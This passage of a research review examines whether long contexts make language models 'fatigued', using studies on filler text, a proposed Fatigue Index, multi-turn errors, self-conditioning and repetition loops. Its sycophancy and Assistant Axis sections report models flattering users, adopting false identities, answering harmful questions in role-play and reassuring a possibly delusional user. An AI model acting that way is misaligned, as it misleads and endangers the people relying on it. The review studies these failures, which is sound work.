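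Liu doubts that masking measures the effect of length, though. In a separate test, a model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among filler. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to gaps in the position numbers that are longer than any that models see during training. Blanks also lowered the same model's accuracy on MMLU much more than neutral text did. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with that many blanks.

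So some of the large losses that Du and colleagues report probably come from strange input. That weakens the case that length alone causes losses, at least in small models, but it doesn't support the fatigue explanation, because the harmless filler was as long as the harmful filler and neither required any effort.

Competing statements did hurt retrieval. Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river. In a context of 2,048 tokens, one conflicting statement typically cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of what it was in a short prompt, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Statements about other keys, such as a code for some other noun, did little harm. Across 126,473 trials with five models, the share of attention left on the right statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability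 the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%. A near-copy of the right statement draws far more attention away from it than a neutral statement does, so simple dilution by length is not the main cause here. Liu measured attention but did not change it, so these figures are correlations, and they come from models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Ordinary sessions contain a lot of outdated information that competes with the current version. Someone who spends an afternoon revising a budget, for example, leaves many old totals in the context. If the model then quotes an old total, the mistake looks like fatigue, but deleting the old drafts should help more than shortening the conversation in general.

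### When models stop checking

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) describe the behaviour that most resembles a tired person's. They put a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested, which normally reason at length before answering, reasoned less with the passage than they did without it. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

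The researchers looked more closely using an older model, Qwen3-32B, and easier problems. The model reached its first candidate answer only about 12% sooner after the Shakespeare. Most of the reduction came after that point, when the model would normally check its answer, much as a student checks less at the end of a long exam.

But the cause was different. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them, sometimes with the Shakespeare in the context and sometimes without. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare and in 21% without it. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 5% of cases with the Shakespeare and in 11% without it. The reasoning before the cut was identical, so if producing it had worn the model out, removing the Shakespeare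 should not have brought the checking back.

Another condition replaced the Shakespeare with real work, an earlier and unrelated problem from the same test. Four of the five models did better on the olympiad problems after this work than after the Shakespeare. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither condition was consistently worse on a set of science questions and the Shakespeare was presumably longer than the earlier problem.

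*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested longer tasks without filler, giving sixteen open models chains of up to 128 reasoning steps. Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy through 64 steps. At 128, some of the reasoning models were less accurate, with one falling to 70%, while all five ordinary instruction-tuned models still made no mistakes. Since a longer chain adds both work and text, these results count against the idea that either one causes an early decline by itself.

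Difficulty is easy to confuse with both. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents had to make several repairs that depended on one another. Their success fell as the number of dependent repairs grew, even among runs with similar context lengths. Within the same task, runs with longer prompts did very slightly better. An agent that fails late in a long job may therefore be failing because it has reached a harder part of the work.

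### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues nevertheless chose the word "fatigue" for *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, their 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes, and they compute a score for it from three signals inside the model.

One signal is attention to the prompt. The researchers add up the attention that the current token gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt in the last layer, then average over the heads to get *A*. The penalty is *a* = 1 − *A*.

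Another is drift, the distance between the model's current hidden state and its hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The penalty *d* is this distance divided by a fixed constant, with a maximum of 1.

The remaining signal is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Marwah and colleagues treat values between 3.8 and 5.0 as healthy and give them no penalty. If the entropy *E* is below that band, the penalty is *e* = (3.8 − *E*)/3.8. If it is above, the penalty is *e* = (*E* − 5.0)/β, again capped at 1, where β is another fixed constant.

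The Fatigue Index is the weighted sum:

FI = 0.40*a* + 0.25*d* + 0.35*e*

It runs from 0 to 1. An alert switches on when the index reaches 0.50 and off when it falls to 0.40.

The study covers nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Its abstract reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting degradation and a rank correlation of 0.94 with repetition. AUROC is the probability that the index ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. The detailed results instead show an AUROC of 0.976 and correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. They come from a single model, OPT-2.7B, which wrote 27,405 answers of at most 120 tokens each. "Degradation" here means being among the quarter of answers with the most repetition, so both figures in the abstract measure how well the index tracks repetition.

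Marwah and colleagues also ran three stress tests. The first varied length by adding neutral filler to the same question and evidence. With a context of 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout, and drift and entropy varied more than in shorter contexts. The second varied the position of the evidence. Evidence at the front received five to ten times as much attention as evidence in the middle or at the end, so the pattern was not U-shaped. The third compared 16-bit and 4-bit numbers inside the model. Attention and drift hardly changed, but entropy dipped lower with 4 bits. Because of a plotting error, the researchers reconstructed the 4-bit entropy curve from summary statistics, so its details mean little.

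A more basic difficulty is that the definition describes a slow decline, but the index is high almost from the start. In OPT-2.7B, it rose sharply within the first five tokens and averaged about 0.82, far above the alert threshold.

The entropy band is partly responsible. An entropy of 3.8 corresponds to a choice among about 45 equally likely tokens, and 5.0 to about 148. All nine models had an average entropy below 3.8. The small model that completed "Mary had a little lamb" with 85% confidence has an entropy below 2.5 however it spreads the other 15% over its vocabulary, so it gets a penalty of at least 0.34. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that such false alarms can happen when a task calls for unusual entropy. But low entropy is normal when a model quotes a document, writes code or gives a plain factual answer.

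Post-training makes this worse because it often teaches models to give definite answers. Llama-2-13B-Chat had an average entropy of only 0.3 because it kept falling into stock refusals. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue", but "habit" better describes a refusal that the model learned in training and gives straight away.

### Different faults, same score

The index is a sum of its signals, so very different outputs can have the same value. The following cases are invented, but each set of penalties is possible under the formula.

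| What the model is doing | Attention penalty *a* | Drift penalty *d* | Entropy penalty *e* | Index | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the prompt but writing normally | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.60 | Repeat the instruction |
| Repeating one phrase with complete certainty | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.60 | Make the choice of tokens more random |
| Producing near-random words | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.60 | Make the choice of tokens less random |
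| Moving on to a new part of a good answer | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.60 | None |

A model that repeats itself and one that rambles need opposite corrections. Even the formula's entropy penalty can't be used to distinguish them, because it counts too little entropy and too much in the same way. A developer who tried to fix the answer in the last row could only make it worse, because that answer is already good.

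Marwah and colleagues recommend inspecting the separate signals as well as the total. This is good advice, and it solves much of the problem if the developer also has the raw entropy. But the developer is then acting on "low attention to the prompt" or "entropy near zero", and the diagnosis of fatigue no longer adds anything.

In people, using one word for several symptoms can be justified if the symptoms share a cause and a remedy. For example, a night's sleep improves attention, mood and reaction time together. The three signals don't change together even in the researchers' own tests, where lower numerical precision changed entropy but barely affected attention and drift.

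### Is it a prediction?

A model that has written the same sentence three times can easily predict the fourth copy, so its entropy falls. Low entropy and repetition in the same 120 tokens are therefore nearly two measurements of one event. Entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.976 for the full index. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and note that the index's small lead over entropy only partly answers the concern.

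The index predicts repetition only if its early values indicate later repetition. When the researchers used only the first 20 tokens of each answer, the correlation with repetition dropped to about 0.4. This is some evidence of prediction, although some of the repetition may already have begun by then. Drift is the more interesting signal because its definition doesn't refer to predictability, and it reached an AUROC of 0.929 by itself. It is still unclear whether drift rises before the repetition or only along with it.

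Attention to the prompt has the largest of the index's three weights, but it scored only 0.307 as a detector of severe repetition, which is worse than chance. If the researchers treated low attention as the sign of trouble, as the index does, then answers with lower attention tended to repeat less. Marwah and colleagues defend the weight on the grounds that attention reflects instruction-following, not repetition. This is reasonable in principle, and research on instruction drift gives it some support. But they didn't measure whether the index predicts lapses in instruction-following, so no direct test supports the weight.

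OPT-2.7B is also very different from a frontier model. Meta released OPT in 2022, without post-training. On average, 40% to 47% of the tokens in its answers were repeats, even though the answers were at most about 90 words long. A current assistant that did this would be considered broken. In the nine-model comparison, small instruction-tuned models lost entropy sooner than untuned ones, the order reversed at around 7 billion parameters, and at 13 billion the tuned model did worse again. The comparison included only one or two models at each point, each trained on different data, so this pattern could have many causes.

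Marwah and colleagues state that conversation, code and tool use remain unexplored. Outsiders can't easily study these uses in commercial models, because the index needs attention weights and hidden states that companies rarely expose. So if an agent gets worse in its third hour, there is no evidence yet that the index would detect the change, or that its value would mean the same thing as in a 120-token answer from OPT.

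### Pause, clear, fill

A pause can't change the index, because all three signals depend only on the text and the weights.

Clearing the context works at once, whereas mentally tired people recover only gradually. In a new prompt, drift starts from zero by definition, and the index climbs back within about five tokens. Du and colleagues cleared the context by having the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only those facts and the question. On school maths with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the benefit comes from reciting, which also helped when there was no filler, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, but most of it must come from removing the filler.

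Something similar happens in long web searches. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that four flagship models gave up, or offered uncertain wrong answers, long before their context windows were full. Methods that shortened the context got them searching again. Xia and colleagues see these methods mainly as a way to make a model try for longer, so the improvement doesn't come purely from shortening the text. Someone who considers clearing the context a form of rest could still cite these results as evidence of fatigue, but would have to explain why the rest takes no time.

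Fatigue is least convincing as an explanation when the added text is idle filler. An hour of blank pages might bore a person, but it wouldn't use up their capacity for hard sums. Yet Du and colleagues found that blanks damaged the performance of several models. Irrelevant passages of Shakespeare also cut reasoning short. Marwah and colleagues also used neutral filler in the length test for the Fatigue Index, to keep the difficulty of the task constant. Attention to the prompt, the most heavily weighted sign of "fatigue", was worst in the condition that added text but no work.

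### The case for keeping the word

Marwah and colleagues call "cognitive fatigue" an "intentional analogy", chosen to make the index easy to interpret. They don't claim that models feel tired, and they warn that taking the term literally could mislead users. On this view, cognitive fatigue is defined operationally as whatever the index measures, and the only question is whether measuring it is useful. Engineers similarly speak of metal fatigue without implying that metal has feelings.

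In engineering, "fatigue" no longer refers to a feeling of tiredness, but it still implies that use causes damage. Metal fatigue builds up with each cycle of loading, so engineers can count the cycles and replace a part before it breaks. The Fatigue Index doesn't track this kind of damage, since it can rise with filler and falls as soon as the text is removed. The analogy then implies only that output gets worse as it gets longer, which "degradation" already describes.

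Marwah and colleagues have themselves moved partly in this direction. An earlier version of *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* called fatigue a "runtime state variable", which suggests a condition of the model. The current version calls it a "runtime risk indicator" and limits the main validated claim to detecting repetition while the model writes.

Such a detector could be useful because it takes little compute, requires no retraining, and could let a service stop a looping answer before the user has to read it. Marwah and colleagues use separate thresholds for turning the alert on and off, which cut the number of switches per answer from about 20 to fewer than two. But a few lines of code can find repeated phrases in the text without access to the model's internals. To improve on that, the index would have to give an earlier warning, and its correlation of about 0.4 after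 20 tokens is the only evidence so far that it might. Marwah and colleagues haven't yet compared the index with simpler monitors.

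## What a model picks up from the conversation: its own errors and the user's habits

Blank filler can make a model's answers worse, but real conversations contain meaningful text, including the model's earlier guesses and mistakes, the user's opinions, and the subject under discussion. Any of this can change the next reply through in-context learning. When it does, people tend to say the model got confused, lost confidence or became too eager to please.

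These descriptions predict different behavior. A person who has lost confidence hedges and commits to fewer answers, while a confused person should recover once someone restates all the facts. Eagerness to please should grow as the model gets more information about the user.

### One message or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models do worse when a user gives the same information over several messages instead of all at once. In one of their maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add his hourly rate, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers just before the last message will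 probably say three hours.

The researchers split 600 tasks this way, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran 15 models ten times on each version. Another model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Scores were 39% lower on average when the information was spread over several messages. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in one message. The models then kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. On database queries, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original request, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 with separate messages.

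Length is an unlikely cause, because every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000, according to the 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' paper. The scoring even favoured the split version of the tasks, because a model could answer several times and got credit for its best attempt.

The drop could mean that models became less able or less reliable, so the researchers measured both. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated runs of a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For example, a model that always solves six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four has an average and an aptitude of 60, and an unreliability of 0. If another model solves each of nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, it also averages about 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.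 Splitting the information lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, and good and bad runs of the same task ended up about 50 points apart.

A general loss of ability would have lowered the good runs much more. What happens early in a particular conversation seems to matter a lot. Turning off the deliberate randomness in token choice still left a gap of about 30 points, which Laban and colleagues attribute to tiny early differences that grow from turn to turn.

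Models can go wrong by answering too early. In maths and programming, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the models may have waited longer on easier tasks. But Laban and colleagues also found that successive attempts at programs, queries and summaries got longer, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message. That fits a model that patches its old answer instead of starting again.

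"Lost confidence" therefore describes the opposite of what happens, since these models commit too early and then stick to what they wrote. "Confused" is more accurate, but its prediction is only partly correct. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the information was split across messages. A final message repeating all the pieces raised this to 76.6, but the same list in a new chat gave 90.9. Since that final message put all the necessary information in a good position at the end of the context, the earlier conversation must have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of all their requirements and paste it into a new chat.

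Several turns did no harm when the model could complete each part separately. In a translation task, each message added two sentences of a German document, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did as well as when they received the whole document at once. If the models were tiring, they should have done worse there too, and each additional turn should have done at least about as much damage as the one before. But as the researchers split the same complex tasks into more pieces, GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. Over half of the increase came from the first split.

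Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss both with and without document retrieval. It also found that splitting a question changed which documents the search returned.

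*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real follow-up questions from patients instead of artificial ones. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also dropped on the second question, then roughly levelled off. Follow-up questions may be harder, but either way, fatigue doesn't usually cause a sudden drop followed by a plateau.

### Taking out the model's own words

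If a model's earlier guesses make its final answer worse, deleting them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using finished conversations in which information was split across several messages. They replaced every earlier reply by the model with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

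The average change was small, but results differed widely by task and model. Without the earlier replies, scores rose by 0.22 on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software, but fell by 0.13 on programming, probably because the old replies contained useful code. On average, DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without them, while the other four models did better.

Because replacing replies with one word also shortens the context, Li and colleagues took 264 conversations and compared a single "Acknowledged" with enough copies of it to match the original word count. The gains were 0.069 and 0.068, so the improvement here came from removing what the old replies said rather than from shortening the context.

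Still, splitting the information had lowered the five models' scores by between 0.14 and 0.22, far more than the average gain from removing their replies. Most of the loss remained when the context held only the user's messages and acknowledgements. Perhaps the models answered the latest message instead of the whole request. Laban and colleagues had noticed that models rely too heavily on the first and last turns. The average gain also understates the harm from bad replies, because the method removes good replies too.

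Li and colleagues then chose 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite all its later replies. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. The reply's distance from the end made almost no difference. Some of these improvements must be luck, since the researchers started from poor results and tried about six replacements per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, 43 changed the result in the same direction every time. So replacing one bad reply can sometimes improve a conversation, but it's hard to know in advance which one to replace.

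### Planted errors

A model can seem to tire over a long task even if its accuracy per step never changes. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the chance of completing *t* steps without error is *p^t*. At 99% accuracy per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and then ask whether accuracy per step stays constant.

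The researchers gave models a list of common words with a number for each. In every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total and answer without reasoning in writing first. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy declined over the following turns. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so old mistakes didn't automatically lower the score. People, by contrast, usually get better at such a task with practice.

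To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline after an error-free history had to come from length. Some models did decline, but they did even worse when a history with the same number of turns contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

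Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not histories containing errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, yet their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. In-context learning can explain this. Models are trained to produce likely continuations, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

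Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards for correct answers may make a model less likely to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from previous turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked much less reliably. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped models that didn't reason, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

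This seems to contradict Laban and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much as other models when information was split across turns, but the tasks differ. In the running total task, the context contains everything needed for the next step, so a model can do the sum without imitating its earlier ones. When a request is incomplete, a model that answers anyway has to assume something. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer than the others', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. So a model that uses reasoning to avoid copying its mistakes can still build on a bad guess.

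Self-conditioning may also matter outside such artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, with an agent repeating or building on its own mistake. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is partly subjective.

### Twenty turns, three histories

Suppose an assistant has a shop's price list in its context, and a user asks for the cost of twenty orders, one per turn. A tester writes three versions of the replies, all with the same number of tokens. In the first, every total is correct. In the second, every total is £10 too high, and the user never comments. In the third, the replies only confirm that the order has arrived. The twenty-first order is for 7 notebooks at £3.20 each, so the correct total is £22.40.

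| Earlier replies | Fatigue predicts | Discouragement predicts | Dilution predicts | In-context learning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct totals | Worse than in a new chat | No decline | Somewhat worse than in a new chat | As good as in a new chat, or better |
| Totals £10 too high | As bad as after correct totals | Worse, if the model detects the errors | Same as after correct totals | Worse, quite possibly £32.40 |
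| Neutral confirmations | Little or no decline, since nobody did any sums | No decline | Same as after correct totals | Perhaps another confirmation instead of a price |

Fatigue and dilution both predict that models will do equally well after correct and wrong totals, because the amount of work and text is the same. But Sinha and colleagues' models that answered without reasoning did much worse after wrong totals. Dilution, or another effect of length, could still explain why some of them also declined after a correct history. Fatigue also gives the wrong prediction if the work in an invented transcript doesn't count because the model never did it. It would then predict no decline in any of the three versions.

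Discouragement is harder to rule out, since it would also lead to worse answers after errors. The kind of mistake would help distinguish it from in-context learning. A discouraged person might hedge, give up or make various mistakes, whereas a model that has picked up the pattern should repeat the same £10 error. The tester could also leave the totals correct and have the user reject them. A discouraged model would be expected to get worse in that case too, and some models do write as if distressed after repeated rejection.

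### Agreement with the user

Users leave patterns in the context as well. To measure their effect, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation. The conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens. (Sycophancy is the usual term for excessive agreement or flattery.)

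Jain and colleagues then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, in which the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Another model judged the advice and counted it as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault by that person. Without any context, the rate of sycophantic advice ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. To separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of having any conversation in context, the researchers compared the student's real conversation, a memory profile (a summary of facts about the student), and unrelated conversations of the same length as the real one.

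A good part of the effect came from having any conversation in the context, even an unrelated one. A student's real conversation raised Gemini's rate by 12 percentage points, and unrelated conversations raised it by 9. For GPT 4.1 Mini, the increases were 4 and 5 points. Llama 4 Scout had larger increases, of 25 and 15 points, but the researchers had to exclude a large share of the contexts because the model produced nonsense with them. Eagerness to please a particular person doesn't explain why text about no one in particular would have this effect.

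Memory profiles had a much bigger effect on some models, raising the rate by 45 points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A profile is shorter than the conversation it summarises, so length can't be the reason. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have contributed as much to the increase as the facts about the student. GPT 5.1's rate didn't change significantly with either the real conversations or the profiles, which suggests that growing agreement is not inevitable.

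For political views, the content of the conversation mattered. The students rated how closely short explanations of policy matched their own opinions, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding their conversation made no significant difference overall, but the more accurately a model could infer a student's politics from it, the closer the match. Each step up a five-point scale of accuracy added 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For personal advice, by contrast, how well a model understood the student's personality made no significant difference.

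"Too eager to please" describes both results, although only one depends much on knowing the user. Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without context instead of tracking them from turn to turn, so their study doesn't show that agreement rises steadily during a session.

### When the subject changes the character

Some conversations change a model's whole manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a trace of this in the internal activity of three open models. They recorded each model's average activity in each of up to 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the model's average activity when it answered as its normal self. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

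Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to take on other identities. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience in software. So the axis is connected to behaviour as well as wording.

Lu and colleagues then had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of the three other models acted as the user.

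Fatigue doesn't explain the difference, since debugging for 15 turns should be at least as tiring as talking about feelings. Pure dilution doesn't explain it either, because the models had no system prompt whose share of attention could shrink. Their assistant character comes from post-training and is in the weights throughout.

The drift also depended more on the latest message than on a gradual build-up. The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If every emotional message pushed the model a little further, the message would probably predict the movement better. A conversation can still escalate, because what a user writes at turn ten depends on the first nine turns.

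A change of subject can return a model to its usual assistant behaviour. In one case, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Questions about the character's background moved Qwen away from the assistant end, while requests for practical explanations moved it back. After enough practical requests, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. If fatigue or dilution were the explanation, Qwen should have been further from its normal behaviour by then, because the conversation was longer. "Getting carried away" is a better description than "tired", because people who get carried away often calm down when someone asks them a practical question.

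The drift can be dangerous. In another conversation, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages while preventing the model's activity from moving too far from the assistant end, and Qwen then gave more cautious answers. The same method reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on a set of prompts that use role-play to get them, without lowering scores on tests of ability. All these results come from models with at most 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, and mostly from simulated users. It's unclear whether the strongest current models drift in the same way with real people.

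## Repetition and "boredom"

When a model carelessly processes the two-hundredth invoice of the day, a user may well say that it is bored. If that description is accurate, monotony should lower the model's effort and variety should restore it. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) cites strong evidence that people's performance is even more likely to decline in repetitive tasks than in other tasks that need sustained attention.

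In-context learning should have nearly the opposite effect. Repetition should make further repetition more likely, and two hundred correctly processed invoices should help the model with the next one.

People who call a model bored may mean that it is stuck copying a pattern, that it writes as a bored person would, or that it works less well because the work is monotonous. These claims need separate evidence, since a model could complain about every invoice it processes and still process them all correctly.

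### How a model copies a pattern

Much of the copying comes from induction heads, like the one that completed "Mary had a little lamb". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". In the small models where researchers first worked out the mechanism, it takes two steps. A head in an early layer adds to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

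*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by what they do with a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them only when they repeat, by copying from the first occurrence. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses this kind of test and describes induction heads as a central copying mechanism. In its ordinary models, 13 to 15 heads passed the threshold on a sequence of 128 tokens.

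The same heads matter for learning from examples. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), switching off 1% of them substantially reduced what models learned from a few examples, and hurt performance more there than on questions without examples. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises earlier work suggesting that nearly all heads contribute something to copying, so these heads are probably not the only ones involved.

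### Repeated sentences, in old models and newer ones

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probabilities a model gives its tokens. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of each token in each repetition. If the sentence were "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after the first "I love" with its probability after the second. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further repetitions, the average probability rose almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. This happened even with strings of random words, although ordinary sentences reached high probabilities sooner.

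Boredom would make a writer more likely to write something else after the tenth "I love oranges", so it doesn't explain why the model keeps repeating the sentence. Simple imitation doesn't explain it either, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in the model's training text repeated the one before.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to make each repetition less probable than the last. Afterward, the model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text no worse. A small change in training can therefore teach a model to avoid repetition, so a model that varies its wording isn't necessarily bored.

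Larger models and better post-training data made such loops less common, but they returned with models that reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same short passage at least 20 times. When the software always picked the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest, which suggests that difficulty triggers looping.

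Pipis and colleagues explain part of this with a calculation. Suppose the right next step follows 70% of the time in the training data, and a return to the start follows 30% of the time. A model that hasn't learned which of five possible steps is right will divide the 70% equally, giving each step 14%. Returning to the start still has 30%, so a program that always picks the most probable option returns every time. The researchers reproduced such loops by training small models to find paths through a puzzle with five branches. When they made the right branch easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

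They call this "risk aversion", also a psychological term, but their calculation defines it exactly and shows how to reverse it. Choosing tokens more randomly also reduces looping, although the answers are still longer than necessary. Once a loop has started, it can strengthen itself. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of another repetition rose towards 1 as the loop went on.

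In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. One small reasoning model looped on 62% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on 5% to 7%. In the models the team examined closely, loops of whole statements tended to start when the model got stuck and kept making new attempts. It restated the same ideas in different words before repeating itself exactly. At that point the model's entropy fell almost to zero, which would count as a sign of fatigue under the index in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*.

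Models asked to repeat a single word may drift into unrelated text, and this failure does look like a search for novelty. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an early layer that does not distinguish the repeated word from the first token of the context, so the repeated word receives too much attention.

### More examples of the same task

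Developers sometimes put hundreds of solved examples of one task into the context before asking a new question. The resulting text is very repetitive, yet accuracy often rises. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. GPT-4o improved less steadily. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and had models infer the new rule from examples. Without examples, models scored around 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gave the right answer that often. GPT-5's accuracy then rose steadily as examples were added and levelled off at around 32 examples.

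Smaller models can get worse when there are too many examples in the prompt. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of a set of science questions correctly with 256 examples and 73% with 512. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found a sharp drop in performance beyond 900 examples. More examples also mean a longer context, and length alone can hurt small models, so these declines need not be a sign of boredom. Many of the examples may also add little. *From Few to Many* (2025) reports that a small number of well-chosen examples could match or beat the full set on some tasks.

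Attributing a change to monotony requires comparing a monotonous context with a varied one. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *LLM Task Interference*. They gave four models a history of six exchanges, all from one task and all with correct answers, then asked a question from either the same task or a new one. When the last question was about abstract algebra, accuracy changed as follows compared with asking it in a new chat.

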